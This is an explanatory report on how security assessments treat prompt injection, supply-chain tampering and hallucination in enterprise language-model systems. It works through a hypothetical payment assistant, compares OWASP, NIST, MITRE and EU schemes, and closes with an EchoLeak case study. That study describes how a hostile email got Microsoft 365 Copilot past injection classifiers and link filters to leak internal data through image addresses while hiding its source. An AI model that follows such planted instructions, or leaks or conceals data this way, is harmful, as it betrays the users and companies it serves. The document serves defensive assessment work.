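# Prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and hallucination in security assessments of enterprise language models

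## What the three failures are and what a security assessment asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into systems that answer customers, search internal files and carry out office tasks, and they commission security assessments of them as they do for other software that handles money or private data. Three kinds of failure recur in the findings. In a prompt injection, the model treats text as an instruction even though it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. In a supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with a component of the system before the company receives it. In a hallucination, the model presents something false or unsupported as fact. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the security non-profit OWASP lists the three separately in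 the 2026 edition of its widely used list of risks, with hallucination under the broader heading of misinformation.

### One wrong payment instruction, three causes

Suppose a wholesaler's accounts department uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant searches internal documents, reads the department's shared mailbox and sends replies. A customer writes to ask which bank account to pay an invoice into, and the assistant replies with the wrong account number.

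Suppose a stranger had emailed the shared mailbox a week earlier. Most of the email was an ordinary enquiry, but in one passage the stranger instructed the assistant to give out a new account number whenever a customer asked about payment. No employee opened the email. When the customer's question arrived, the assistant searched the mailbox for payment information, found the stranger's email and followed the instruction.

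Or suppose the mailbox contains no malicious emails. The assistant's developers use free software, maintained by volunteers, to lay out outgoing emails. A thief got into one volunteer's account and published a new version with a few extra lines of code that replace any bank account number with the thief's own. The wholesaler's servers installed the update overnight. The model wrote the correct number, but the layout software changed it before the email was sent.

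The last version involves no thief. The customer asked where to send a payment in euros. The wholesaler has a euro account, but nobody had given the assistant the document that lists it. The assistant's search returned a page about sterling payments, and the model made up a euro account number. The number had the right length and followed the right bank's name, but it belongs to nobody or to a bystander.

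The customer cannot tell from the reply which of these happened. For a while, neither can the wholesaler.

### Tokens, tools, packages and weights

The input behind the wholesaler's reply includes system instructions, which the developers wrote and the customer never sees, the user's request, and retrieved text, meaning documents or emails that a search fetched for the model to answer from. Software joins these end to end and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The model receives one long sequence of these numbers and predicts its continuation.

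Developers have tried to keep the parts distinct by putting markers around the untrusted ones. Willison (2025), the independent developer who named the problem in 2022, explains in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, that this is weak because the markers become more numbers in the same sequence. In a demonstration, he got past them with a text that contained no markers.

Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the typed-in data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting an equivalent for language models, because a model only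 predicts the next token and has no separate channel for data. Training can make a model favour the developer's text over a stranger's, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between the two. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. A model only emits text. It becomes an agent when developers let that text set off actions over several steps. They tell the model which tools exist, such as a mailbox search or a send command, and in what format to request them. When the model produces a request in that format, known as a tool call, ordinary software outside the model carries it out and adds the result to the sequence, and the model predicts again. The wholesaler's assistant makes at least two such calls, one to search and one to send. Because separate software carries out the calls, the company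 can refuse one whatever the model produced. According to David C, the worst case without such a refusal is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In Willison's examples, an injected translation program with no tools might talk like a pirate, whereas an injected email assistant might forward somebody's password-reset messages.

The remaining terms concern how the system was built. A package is a bundle of reusable code with a name and a version number. Developers download packages from a registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One package usually pulls in others, so a company may run code from hundreds of people it has never heard of. The model also arrives as files, which hold its weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that the computer uses to calculate every prediction. A programmer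 with enough time can read a package's source code and see what it does, but can't learn what a model does by reading its weights.

### Where each definition stops

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection because the system read it as part of its work. A customer who typed instructions into a chat window to override the developers' and get another customer's invoices would be attempting a direct prompt injection. In both cases, the sender tries to give the system instructions they have no authority to give. The customer may ask about an invoice but may not change the rules for who can see it.

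In jailbreaking, the attacker is normally the user, who tries to defeat restrictions that the model's maker built in, for instance to get a recipe for a weapon. The stranger in the example does not need the model to do anything it would ordinarily refuse, since sending account numbers to customers is the assistant's job. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreak attempts may block the request for a weapon recipe but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, because only the second attack depends on what the particular application can access.

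Jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap, because some restrictions are written in the system instructions, where an injection can override them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, accept that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. Willison, in a January 2024 note in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, objects to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifying jailbreaking this way. For an assessor, testing for both matters more than how they are classified.

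A message that contains false information but no instructions to the assistant is also at the edge of the definition. If the stranger's email had only stated a false account number, the assistant might have given the same reply. That would be ordinary invoice fraud with software in place of the clerk, and a filter that looks for instructions would have found none.

Supply-chain compromise involves deliberate tampering, which an ordinary bug does not. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list vulnerable dependencies (packages with known weaknesses that a system relies on) beside tampered weights and malicious add-ons, which makes sense in a survey of everything that can go wrong at that stage. But if the layout package had dropped the last digit of long account numbers because of an honest mistake, the customer would again have received a wrong number without anyone having tampered with anything. Some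 bugs do give an attacker a way in, but that attacker exploits a weakness the maintainers left by accident, after the company has installed the package. The difference affects the advice, because the usual remedy for a bug is to install the newest version promptly, and in the wholesaler's case the newest version was the malicious one.

Hallucination is the hardest of the three to fit into a security report. The model produces true and invented account numbers by the same process of prediction, and no step in that process checks them with the bank. Because the definition says "unsupported", a model that guessed the euro number correctly, with no document to go on, would have failed in the same way. Yet no intruder is involved. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a community guide, defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction,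 and the euro reply is hard to fit under any of these. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, met the same difficulty when they matched OWASP's 2025 list to the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Prompt injection and supply-chain risk each had counterparts in the catalogue. Misinformation had none, which they attributed to its arising from how models generate text rather than from an implementation flaw.

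### What an assessment does

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a still useful NIST publication (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), defines an assessment as determining how effectively a system "meets specific security objectives". Somebody therefore has to state the objectives, and their wording can decide the result. The invented euro number passes if the wholesaler's objective is that no outsider can alter a payment instruction, but all three replies fail if the objective is that customers receive only account numbers in the company's ledger.

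The next step is to set the scope, which states which systems the assessors may examine, which they must leave alone and what kinds of test they may run. If another company hosts part of the system, as is common with language models, that company usually has to consent too. The assessors then draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they could reach and what they would want. For the wholesaler, it would include a stranger who can send email and a thief who can publish a package. The euro reply has no obvious place in a threat model that lists only attackers.

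Scarfone and colleagues distinguish testing, in which assessors run the system and compare its behavior with what is expected, from examination, in which they read configurations, logs and design documents. Assessors also interview staff. Testing gives a more accurate picture, but a narrow one, because assessors work under time limits that attackers may not have. Examination is better for finding weaknesses in policy and configuration. The wholesaler installs updates overnight without reviewing them, and an assessor would more likely learn this from a settings file or a conversation than from sending the assistant a thousand questions.

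OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers of language models to plant attack text where an outsider could put it and let it reach the model by the normal route, through any filters in place. The model version, tools and permissions should match those used in production. Testers should run each attack several times, because the same input can produce different outputs. For agents, the guide says to report the result as a rate instead of a single pass or fail, and to count anything left untested as a finding.

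An ordinary finding describes a weakness, how to reproduce it, how severe it is and what to do about it. Severity depends on context, so the guide has testers weigh the harm against the likelihood that an attacker can get the text in, and consider whether an alert would bring someone in time to prevent the damage. It also warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact. For example, if one reply in 200 gave a wrong account number, a wholesaler that answers 2,000 payment questions a year would send out ten. The recommended fix should address the root cause, which for the tampered package may be that nobody reviews updates, more than the particular update that did the damage. The assessors test again after the company has applied the fix.

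The guide also divides the testing of an AI system among conventional security testing, validation of the model's performance, and simulated attacks on the model. Roughly, the wholesaler's package failure would fall to the conventional testers, the email to those who simulate attacks, and the euro number to whoever checks that the model answers correctly. When the purpose of that last check is functional correctness, the guide treats it as a non-security use of validation. A company's quality team can therefore know about a hallucination problem that its security assessors never see.

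### Four questions for comparing cases

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that a list of attack names tells developers too little. They also want to know where in a system's life cycle a failure arises, what authority the model had, how defences fit together, and which trust boundary failed. A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source enters a part of the system that gives it more trust. Four simpler questions cover much of this and can also apply to failures with no attacker: whether there is an adversary, where the failure enters, what test would have found it, and what stops it or limits the harm.

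| | Hostile email | Tampered package | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A stranger who can send email | A thief with a volunteer's publishing account | None |
| Point of entry | The mailbox search, when the email joins the model's input | The overnight update, before any customer writes | The model's generation of the reply |
| Test that would have found it | Planting harmless test instructions in emails and counting how often the assistant follows them | Checking who published the update and what it changed; comparing the model's text with the message sent | Asking questions whose answers are missing from the documents |
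| What stops it or limits the harm | Restricting the assistant's tools once it has read a stranger's text | Holding updates for review before installation | Declining to answer without a source |

Even asking whether there is an adversary does not always separate the cases cleanly. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that answered from the documentation of one of his own programs. When someone asked it for the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation included a sample prompt about playing a gerbil, and the search retrieved it because it always returns the most similar passages, even when none are relevant. Willison classes this as an accidental indirect prompt injection. The text acted as an instruction though nobody meant it to, so a filter designed to catch attackers' habits might well have missed it.

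The answers to the last question overlap too. The wholesaler could have ordinary software compare every account number in an outgoing message with the ledger and hold back any message that does not match. This check would catch the stranger's number and the invented one, but it would catch the thief's only if it ran after the layout package, in code the thief had not changed. In all three cases, a customer would avoid the loss by calling a phone number from an old invoice to confirm the account before paying.

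## How OWASP and NIST separate the three, and what incident records show

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks for people who build software around a language model. The first version came out in August 2023, according to the revision history in OWASP (2024), and the "2025" edition followed in November 2024. OWASP (2026) posted the current edition on 3 August 2026. Every edition has had separate entries for prompt injection, the supply chain and false output, which seem to match the wholesaler's three wrong replies. But the definitions of these entries overlap, which affects how far anyone can trust a count of incidents.

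### Three entries in the 2026 list

An SC Media article and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) list the risks in the new edition in the same order. OWASP helped produce the SC Media article, and Invicti sells security-testing software. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure (leaking private data) and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs). Supply chain is fourth and misinformation is seventh.

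| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 scope gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Instructions hidden in images, audio or video; injections that stay in an agent's memory; the greater damage an agent can do |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Misplaced trust in model files and similar artifacts |
| Misinformation | 9, as "overreliance" | 9 | 7 | False output that misleads other software as well as people |

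OWASP's definition of prompt injection no longer requires an attacker. The earlier wording of *LLM01* described an attacker manipulating the model through crafted inputs, whereas *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* requires only that prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* paraphrases the 2026 version, in which the input may come from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, so long as it changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. This includes Willison's gerbil, which nobody planted, and an honest question that happens to make the assistant misbehave, even though nobody has claimed an authority they lack. A count of prompt injections under this definition can therefore include incidents that were not attacks.

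The 2026 additions mostly concern agents. Invicti explains that an injection written into an agent's memory, or into the documents it searches, affects every later conversation that draws on the same store. The stranger's email to the wholesaler is an example, since it stays in the mailbox and the assistant can find it again whenever a customer asks about payment. A Japanese column on the new edition, NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), quotes another case from the OWASP text. Someone with few privileges writes in a place that insiders trust, such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. An employee's model reads the text and acts on it with the employee's credentials, which lets the attacker do things they could never have done directly.

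OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers much more than tampering. It includes anything that can damage the integrity of training data, models and the platforms they run on, such as outdated packages, unclear software licences and a supplier that changes its privacy policy so that it can train on customers' data. According to SC Media, the 2026 entry extends to third-party models, training data, adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour) and other model artifacts, most of which the 2025 text already mentioned. Invicti names one addition, "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means using a model file without proof of where it came from. OWASP also has a separate entry for data and model poisoning, so a company that downloads a deliberately corrupted model could file the event under either heading.

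OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defined misinformation as false or misleading output that appears credible. The 2026 definition, again in Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading and credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Causes of misinformation include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. The definition does not specify whether anyone intended the output to be false. When the wholesaler's assistant follows the stranger's email and gives a customer a wrong account number that is credible enough to redirect a payment, prompt injection is the cause and misinformation is the result.

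### From overreliance to misinformation

In the first version of OWASP's list, *LLM09* was originally "overreliance": people or systems depending on a language model for decisions or content without enough oversight. The entry treated hallucination as the reason such dependence was dangerous, not as the risk itself. On this reading, the wholesaler's fault was letting the assistant send account numbers that nobody had checked.

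A revised wording of OWASP's *LLM09* kept the title "Overreliance" but began with the model giving erroneous information in an authoritative manner. Harm still depended on someone trusting that information. The 2025 edition renames the entry "Misinformation" and treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse. It also adds retrieval from verified sources, further training of the model and automatic checks on important outputs to the first version's recommendations of oversight, continuous validation and disclaimers.

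The 2026 definition partly returns to the 2023 focus on reliance. It requires that the output be able to influence a decision or an action, so an assessor has to find out who or what relies on it. In 2023, OWASP largely had in mind a person reading a screen, who might notice a disclaimer, but a payment program that takes an account number from the assistant will not notice one.

### A vote and 6,639 incidents

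OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 it tested that judgement against incident records, as Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explains in the press release from OWASP (2026). According to the software-security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. They sorted 6,639 of the records, and the rest, about one in seven, lacked enough detail.

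The vote kept three quarters of the weight, and incident records got one quarter. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), defended the split by saying that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incident records were still enough to shift an entry when they differed greatly from the vote.

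Practitioners' votes and the incident records differed most on two of the three failures, prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the list of ten based on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident records, a gap Invicti calls the widest in the list. Because of the incident records, misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, while prompt injection stayed first.

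A weighted average of positions does not seem to explain how prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote and, at best, eleventh in the incidents, which would give it an average no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means second place in both, its average would be 2.0 and it should have ranked first. In that case, either OWASP combined something finer than positions, such as scores in which the vote for prompt injection was overwhelming, or its leads made an allowance for the low incident count. ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one balance determined every final rank, but Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason prompt injection stayed first. If Invicti is right, the case for ranking it first depends largely on whether that explanation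 is sound.

### Why so few recorded injections

OWASP argues that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. It calls this the "defense effect". This explanation has some merit, because a database of successful attacks can't show how many attempts failed, and a company that spends heavily to reduce a risk should expect fewer incidents.

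But the same people are pessimistic about those defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their injections faster than models learn to detect them, and the leads' main advice is to assume that the model will be fooled. Defences this weak seem unlikely to have pushed the top risk out of the top ten by blocking it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the defences that work are the ones around the model. For example, an assistant might follow a stranger's instruction to forward a file, but ordinary software might then block the transfer. The injection would have succeeded, but nobody would report it because nothing leaked.

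The explanation also fits older weaknesses poorly, because hard work to prevent a weakness doesn't normally make it disappear from the databases. Developers have worked to prevent SQL injection for decades and, unlike prompt injection, it has a reliable fix. Yet it still appears in public records, even for software built around language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports it 11 times among 295 security advisories.

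Under-reporting could account for part of the gap. Vulnerability databases are designed for products that other people install, so a typical record names the package, the affected versions and the version with the fix. If a stranger's email fools an assistant that a wholesaler built for its own use, there is no package for anyone else to update. The wholesaler can tighten the assistant's permissions and tell nobody. A law could require companies to disclose such events, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the newest European reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, does not target them.

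The third possibility is that the injections are in the records under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from a Swiss security blog, describes a diagram in the new edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings. Prompt injection, supply chain and data poisoning are in the outer ring, as entry points. The amplifiers in the middle ring include excessive agency and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). Misinformation, sensitive information disclosure and runaway resource use are at the centre, as final impacts. An attack that starts in the outer ring and reaches the centre has at least two correct labels, and the person recording it usually knows the impact first and may never learn the cause.

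In the wholesaler's case, the customer would report a wrong account number. Unless someone searched the mailbox and found the stranger's email, a classifier reading that report would reasonably label it misinformation. Each such mistake lowers the count for prompt injection by one and raises the count for misinformation by one, so the same error may partly explain both disagreements between the vote and the records. How much it explains depends on how the classifiers handled records with more than one plausible label.

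### One hundred GitHub advisories, read by hand

Shifat and colleagues did something similar to OWASP's classifiers, but by hand and on a small scale. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, publishes advisories about vulnerable packages. The researchers searched those from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found the 295 mentioned above, affecting 133 packages. They excluded packages that had little to do with language models and drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260. Two people independently labeled each advisory with the categories of OWASP's 2025 list. An advisory could have several labels. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.76) and settled their differences by discussion.

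Supply chain had the most advisories, with 44, followed by excessive agency with 20, prompt injection with 18 and sensitive information disclosure with 17. Misinformation had none.

This is close to the reverse of what OWASP found in its incidents, although the advisories are also public vulnerability records from roughly the same period. If defenders had kept prompt injection out of public databases, it should have been scarce in the advisories too, but it ranked third. The exact ranks are not very reliable, because Shifat and colleagues used only 100 advisories and chose them for a connection with language models. Still, the difference between third place and outside the top ten is too large to attribute to chance alone. It suggests that the choice of database and the labelling rules matter at least as much as the strength of defences.

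Prompt injections could be undercounted if each incident had only one label. Of the 18 prompt injections, ten also had the label for improper output handling and ten had the one for excessive agency. Seven had both, so 13 had at least one of these other labels. In one of the 13, an attacker's prompt shaped the arguments that a model passed to a tool, and the system ran them as a command without any check. A person who could assign only one label, and chose it by the step at which the damage happened, might have recorded all 13 as something else, leaving five counted as prompt injections.

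The fields in GitHub's advisories record the package, the severity and the type of coding error, but not whether a language model played any part, so they would not help a classifier find the cases where one did. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to a text-processing tool. Its advisory correctly describes a flaw that lets an attacker run code, but no field records that the attacker gets in through the templates the library uses to build its prompts.

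The 44 supply chain labels need a different caution because nearly every GitHub advisory concerns a component that other software depends on, so almost any of them could qualify under OWASP's broad definition. The most common weakness among the advisories with this label was one that lets an attacker run operating-system commands, followed by missing authentication. These are maintainers' mistakes that an update can fix. The study is good evidence that software around language models contains many ordinary bugs, but not that attackers had tampered with 44 packages.

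An advisory requires a package with a defect that its maintainer can fix, and a false answer usually involves neither a package nor such a defect. Shifat and colleagues suspect that the zero count for misinformation reflects how people report such failures. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found no counterpart for misinformation in the catalogue of software weaknesses. Misinformation's high place in OWASP's records therefore probably comes mostly from the database of AI harms, which covers wrong answers that hurt someone, rather than from the vulnerability databases. (Invicti's article mentions only the vulnerability databases, which makes the result look stranger than it is.) Because the two kinds of source are merged, the ranking depends on how many records each one contributed. A wholesaler deciding how much of a testing budget to spend on each failure shouldn't treat the ranking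 as a measure of how likely each one is.

### NIST, MITRE and the European Union

Other bodies divide up the same ground according to what they want the division for.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Prompt injection | Supply-chain compromise | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Risks to applications | Its own entry | Its own entry, with much else | One cause of misinformation |
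| NIST AI 600-1 | Risks from generative AI | Part of information security | Split between information security and value chain | Its own entry, as confabulation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks | Its own class | Its own class | Only where an attacker causes the false output |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Its own technique | Its own technique | Something an attacker can look for and use |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Properties a system must have | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, in part | Accuracy |

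NIST's AI 600-1, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* of 2024, helps organisations manage twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, three of which matter here. Confabulation is confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. Information security includes direct and indirect prompt injection, along with attacks on training data, code and model weights. Value chain and component integration covers third-party components that a company can't trace or hasn't vetted properly. The wholesaler's tampered package falls under two of these headings, because the theft of a volunteer's account is an information security problem and the habit of installing updates without reading them is a value-chain problem. NIST puts over-reliance under a separate risk, which covers how people and AI systems work together, whereas OWASP's 2023 entry combined over-reliance with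 false output.

NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition is from 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its classes for generative models include supply-chain attacks and indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy covers false output only when an attacker causes it. If a hostile document makes a model misreport a figure, that counts as an integrity violation, but a model that invents an account number without an attacker's influence is outside the taxonomy's scope.

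ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, also consists of things that adversaries do, but two of its techniques involve hallucination. One is to question a model to find things it regularly invents, such as the names of software packages that don't exist. The other is to publish something real under a name the model invented, so that people or agents who trust the model will find it. In both, the model's error is accidental, and the attacker prepares to exploit it.

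Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The cybersecurity passage covers unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Its general wording also fits prompt injection, which it doesn't name. In the wholesaler's case, the invented euro number would be an accuracy problem and the number from the stranger's email a cybersecurity problem. But Article 15 wouldn't apply to the wholesaler, because answering questions about invoices isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit.

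The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the compliance date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A provider has to establish which date applies to its system before an assessor can call a shortfall a breach.

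### Security risk or quality defect

These arrangements reflect a disagreement over whether a hallucination belongs in a security report. OWASP says it does. Its 2025 entry describes a company that offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate. Patients are harmed, the company loses in court, and OWASP notes that this breakdown in safety and security needed no malicious attacker. The 2026 edition adds that a model's output now sets off tool calls, generates code and authorises actions, so that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. Its guidance on overreliance calls for human review of high-impact outputs and counts security configuration among the high-risk uses.

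One objection to treating hallucination as a security problem is that it involves no intruder, which makes it hard to fit under the AI Exchange's definition of security. Two OWASP projects therefore don't quite agree on the question. A second objection is that the category could become too broad. Invicti describes a hypothetical coding assistant that hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. Invicti uses the example to argue for taking misinformation more seriously, but a sceptic could argue that if those wasted hours count as a security incident, so does any time lost to a mistaken bug report from a person.

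The better argument for a distinction is that an attacker acts deliberately. The stranger who emailed the wholesaler supplied the number of an account from which they could withdraw money, and would try again if the first email failed. The invented euro number was not chosen to reach any particular account, and a bank may well reject it. The average error rate over ordinary questions is a sensible measure of the danger from a model's own errors, but a poor measure of the danger from injection, because an attacker will look for the one question in a thousand that works and ask it repeatedly. An assessor who puts both failures on one severity scale needs to allow for this, or rare attacks will look safer than they are.

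ATLAS shows that this argument fails when a model invents the same thing often enough for an outsider to predict it, because the outsider can then exploit the error without tampering with the model. Assessors can test whether a hallucination is random enough to count as a quality defect by asking the same questions many times and checking whether the same false answers recur.

The dispute also affects how to read OWASP's vote. Invicti takes the low ranking of misinformation as a sign that practitioners still picture a chatbot and haven't caught up with agents. But Advait Patel, a security engineer and the creator of another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Security staff may have ranked false answers low because checking answers is somebody else's job in their companies. The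 ranking would then be weak evidence of how dangerous they think a false answer is. A company can settle the matter for itself by listing in an assessment's scope the outputs that reach a customer or a tool unchecked, and naming the team that has to test them.

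## EchoLeak: a hostile email read by Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injections are rare in incident records, but EchoLeak has an official vulnerability number (CVE-2025-32711), a detailed report by its discoverers and an academic case study. Microsoft and the security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee, wait until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and receive internal company data on an outside server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, so the discoverers called the attack "zero-click".

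Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer a question, it retrieves text from the employee's mailbox, stored files and chat history, and from the company's internal sites. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email them. Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the flaw, points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that this exposes Copilot to people outside the company. The wholesaler's assistant is exposed in the same way.

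### From the inbox to an outside server

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who has no account at the company and no access to Copilot, and can only send email. They assume that the company's spam and malware filters let the message through because it is plain text with no malicious attachment.

The email has no effect until the employee uses Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans emails in the background, but Ravia describes a search triggered by the employee's question. He says the email can sit harmlessly in the mailbox for weeks unless somebody asks about a subject it seems relevant to. His team's test email came up for questions on various subjects.

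Microsoft had trained classifiers to detect what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA) and keep them out of the model's input, but they let this email through. Ravia considers such detection inherently difficult, though not hopeless, because instructions to an assistant can look just like instructions to the email's recipient. For example, ordinary office emails also ask people to gather files.

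The model now had the attacker's instructions and the company's documents in one input, and it followed the instructions, which asked for the most sensitive information in that input. The safeguard at this point was that Copilot can read only what the employee has permission to read. Copilot followed this rule, since the employee was entitled to see every document involved, but no rule covered a request from someone without that access that arrived through the employee's assistant. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

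Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so to get the data out of the company, the researchers had it write the data into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically and send the full address to a server, whose owner can read it, so nobody had to click. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise every form a link can take. A content security policy also limited the browser to loading images from a list of approved sites, but one Microsoft service on that list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data along.

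Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the attacker's instructions stopped it from naming the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

In an account of its defences published a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences where possible. EchoLeak got past both kinds. The classifiers are probabilistic, while the link filter and the list of approved sites are fixed rules. Such rules don't guarantee protection against variants of an attack that nobody considered when writing them. In this case, the filter covered too few forms of link and the list allowed too much.

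Reddy and Gujral would have broken the chain earlier, by keeping email from unknown outside senders out of any answer about internal projects. They write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, although in their table of defences they mark a similar measure as failing against the automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so the table rests on reasoning alone. The measure also wouldn't suit the wholesaler's assistant, which has to read outside email to answer it. Designs such as CaMeL are meant to let a system read a stranger's text while limiting what an injected instruction can do.

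### What researchers demonstrated and what attackers did

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, according to Goldman, and found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and finished before the disclosure on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this sort, and that the fix took so long partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then.

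No victims have been reported. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia knew of no affected customers. Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory how it checked. It was well placed to check because the last request in the chain went through one of its own services, whereas an affected employee would have had little to notice. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That description fits the product, which thousands of companies were using, but only researchers are reported to have carried out the attack, so EchoLeak should be counted as a vulnerability rather than an incident.

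Accounts also differ on how much an attacker could have taken. Ravia says any data in the model's input, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes a leak of "limited data" that the victim could already access, and only "in certain conditions". The two descriptions are compatible, because an attacker could have taken anything in the input, but its contents depended on what the employee had asked and what Copilot had retrieved. The employee's permission to read the data does little to make the leak less serious, since the attacker had no such permission.

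Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both ratings appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record with later additions. Microsoft and NIST used the same formula and agreed that the attack was easy, required no account and caused a serious loss of confidentiality. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something, and judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component to something under separate protection. The second difference, over whether the attack crossed a trust boundary, accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the ratings. An assessor who scores a similar finding should state whether they judged that it crossed such a boundary.

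### Genuine software and a true answer

Nobody tampered with Copilot. The model and the software around it were as Microsoft had built them. The attacker supplied only an email, and Copilot followed its instructions although the sender had no authority to give any, which makes this an indirect prompt injection. (The two failures can still be connected: in the later Cline case, an injection in a software build system led to a compromised package.)

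Ravia also classes EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection, though he thinks the chain touches three of OWASP's categories and wants finer ones. Reddy and Gujral map the attack's steps to five entries in OWASP's 2023 list. Even the official record could mislead someone choosing a single label, because its title gives the result, "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and only the description mentions the cause, "AI command injection".

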